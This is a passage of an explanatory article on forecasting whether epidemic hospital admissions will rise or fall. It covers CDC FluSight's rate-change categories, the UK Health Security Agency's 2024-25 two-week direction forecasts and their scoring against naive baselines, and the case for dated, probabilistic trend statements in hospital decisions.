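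The US forecasts also give some support to the claim that models get the trend right when the numbers are wrong. In several of the periods with the worst scores, including the Delta and Omicron waves, the hub's ensemble and other teams predicted "possible or probable" increases or decreases, but the actual changes were faster. The "probable" predictions deserve some credit, but the "possible" ones deserve very little because almost any forecast interval includes some chance of an increase.

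### FluSight's rate-change categories

FluSight explicitly asks teams to forecast direction. For each place and week, a team divides 100% probability among five outcomes for hospital admissions: large decrease, decrease, stable, increase and large increase (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025, *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*). According to release notes for one forecasting package on R-universe, FluSight requested these forecasts only for two weeks ahead in 2022–23, and for every lead time from the following season on.

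CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* defines the change as the difference in weekly admissions per 100,000 people between the target week and the most recent week with official data. CDC based the thresholds between categories on changes in past seasons, and they are the same in every state but vary with lead time. A change of fewer than 10 admissions always counts as stable, so forecasters don't have to predict noise. A fourfold rise from 3 to 12 admissions in a small state is therefore officially "stable".

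Because the categories use differences and not percentages, a rise from 1 to 2 admissions per 100,000 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 11, even though the first is a doubling and the second is growth of 10%. This suits hospitals, which need the same number of extra beds either way. It is less suitable for early warning, because fast growth from a low level may not count as a large increase until the wave is well under way.

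How often each category occurs also depends on the season. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* applied thresholds from past seasons to two recent ones. The two seasons had similar numbers of stable weeks, but 2022–23 had more large increases and decreases than 2023–24. A team's accuracy in one season is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline's accuracy over the same weeks.

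CDC uses the final data at the end of the season to determine which category was correct, but its main evaluations focus on the number of admissions. CDC scored the 2023–24 forecasts by WIS and coverage and gave no results for the categories. The review *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* likewise uses scores for the level of illness and the number of admissions. These evaluations do not show whether the category forecasts beat a baseline, or how quickly their accuracy fell between one and four weeks ahead. A comparison for 2023–24 would also lack the season's most accurate model for admissions, because its team did not forecast the categories (*Flusion (2024)*).

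Some category forecasts are derived from a forecast of size rather than judged separately. The software in R-universe's *Forecasting Influenza in Support of Public Health Decision Making* calculates the five category probabilities from a team's forecast of the number of admissions. If that forecast is too narrow or too high, the direction probabilities will be wrong too.

### Direction two weeks ahead in England

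The UK Health Security Agency has published results for a similar target in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates its forecasts of hospital admissions 14 days ahead. The agency classed a change of at least 20% in the weekly average as an increase or a decrease, and any smaller change as stable. It chose 20% after consulting forecast users. The table gives the share of forecasts in which the outcome the agency considered most likely occurred.

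| | Local health areas | Regions | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 35% | 33% | 56% |
| Influenza | 51% | 59% | 63% |

Kennedy and colleagues compare these figures with 33%, the success rate of guessing at random among three outcomes. By that standard, the local and regional COVID-19 forecasts had practically no skill. The national figures look better, but random guessing is easy to beat. COVID-19 admissions were nearly flat that winter, so a forecaster who predicted "stable" every week might have done as well as the agency or better.

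The success rate also doesn't account for how confident each forecast was, so the agency used the ranked probability score as well. With three outcomes, this score is the average of two squared errors, one in the probability of a decrease and the other in the combined probability of a decrease or no change. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores worse when the actual outcome is further from the one it gave the highest probability.

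| Forecast | Score if admissions increase | If stable | If they decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% increase, 20% stable, 10% decrease | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| One third each | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The agency's national forecasts had average scores of 0.163 for COVID-19 and 0.161 for influenza. (The paper also gives 0.188 and 0.271 for the same forecasts, but the percentages in its abstract match the lower figures.) Assigning each outcome a one-third probability every week would have scored as well for COVID-19 if admissions were stable about 69% of the time, which is plausible for such a flat season. Influenza admissions rose and fell steeply, so the agency's influenza forecasts probably beat an even split.

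For influenza, errors in the forecast number of admissions grew towards the peak in late December, while the direction score stayed fairly steady. This is consistent with the idea that models can still predict an epidemic's direction when their forecasts of its size are poor. But the agency paused its forecasts over Christmas and the New Year, so some are missing around the turning point.

Forecasts that predicted an epidemic's size well did not always predict its direction well. After the season, Kennedy and colleagues rebuilt every possible combination of three of their models. The agency's real influenza forecasts had 47% less error in size than the average combination, but their direction score was 22% worse.

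A tougher test would compare the model with the rule that the current trend will continue. Suppose an epidemic moves in smooth waves with peaks 12 weeks apart, about as close together as some of England's COVID-19 peaks in 2022. Predicting that rising infections will be higher than today, and falling ones lower, is right 92% of the time at one week, 83% at two and 67% at four. A model that gets this direction right 80% of the time at two weeks could therefore be no better than the rule. Predicting that infections will still be moving in the same direction is right 83% of the time at one week, 67% at two and 33% at four, when tossing a coin would be more accurate.

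### What a trend statement needs

A forecast of direction needs a date and a minimum size of change. Without a date, a forecast that "admissions will rise" will nearly always come true eventually. Even with a date, the forecast is too easy to meet if any increase counts, however small. In the worked example, there is a 91% chance that infections will be higher in two weeks, but only a 68% chance that they will be at least 20% higher. There is a 31% chance that they will change by less than 20% and a 1% chance that they will fall by more than 20%.

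A trend statement also needs a probability, because "likely to rise" could mean 55% or 95%, and a forecaster can defend it whatever happens. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* compares epidemic forecasts with weather forecasts, which give a daily chance of rain. If an epidemic forecaster attaches probabilities to dated statements, anyone can check them over many forecasts, as they can with rain forecasts.

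CDC's weekly summaries of its influenza forecasts meet some of these requirements. The mid-November summary in CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicts that national admissions "will likely increase", with 8,300 to 34,400 admissions in the week ending 28 November. It gives a date and a range, but no numerical probability for "likely".

The width of a forecast's range does not always match how uncertain its direction is. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) also predicted a likely increase, though the top of its range was five times the bottom (5,400 to 26,800). A month later, CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) predicted that admissions would "remain stable or have an uncertain trend", even though its range was proportionally narrower (18,100 to 64,300). That range was still wide enough to make "uncertain" the more accurate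 word. Combining it with "stable" is unhelpful because a hospital can keep its rota unchanged if admissions will be stable but needs staff in reserve if the trend is unknown.

Longer outlooks can be even vaguer. In August 2024, CDC expected the coming season's combined peak in hospitalizations for COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be similar to or lower than the previous season's. CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* states that this was not intended as a prediction or a forecast, but still compares it with what happened. The comparison would be more useful if every outlook gave a probability that the peak would be higher than the previous season's.

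### When the direction is enough

There is still a good case for forecasting only the direction. Some users of the English forecasts told the agency that the general direction mattered most to them, while for others the absolute numbers were critical. A national official deciding whether to start a publicity campaign may have little use for a number of admissions. A precise number can also do harm if it leads people to believe the forecaster knows more than anyone could. In the worked example, the central forecast is 75% more infections, but the band runs from a fall of a third to almost a fivefold rise, so it is more honest to report an 86% chance of more infections than today.

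A forecast of direction is enough when a decision depends only on whether numbers will rise. Suppose a hospital is full, and any increase in admissions over the next four weeks would force it to send patients elsewhere at a cost of £400,000. It can avoid this by postponing operations now, which costs £100,000. Postponing is worthwhile if the chance of an increase is above 25%, so the manager should postpone if the forecast probability is 86%, or if it is 61%, the figure for an epidemic with R close to 1. The manager does not need a forecast of the number of patients but does need a probability, because "admissions may rise" does not show whether the chance is above 25%.
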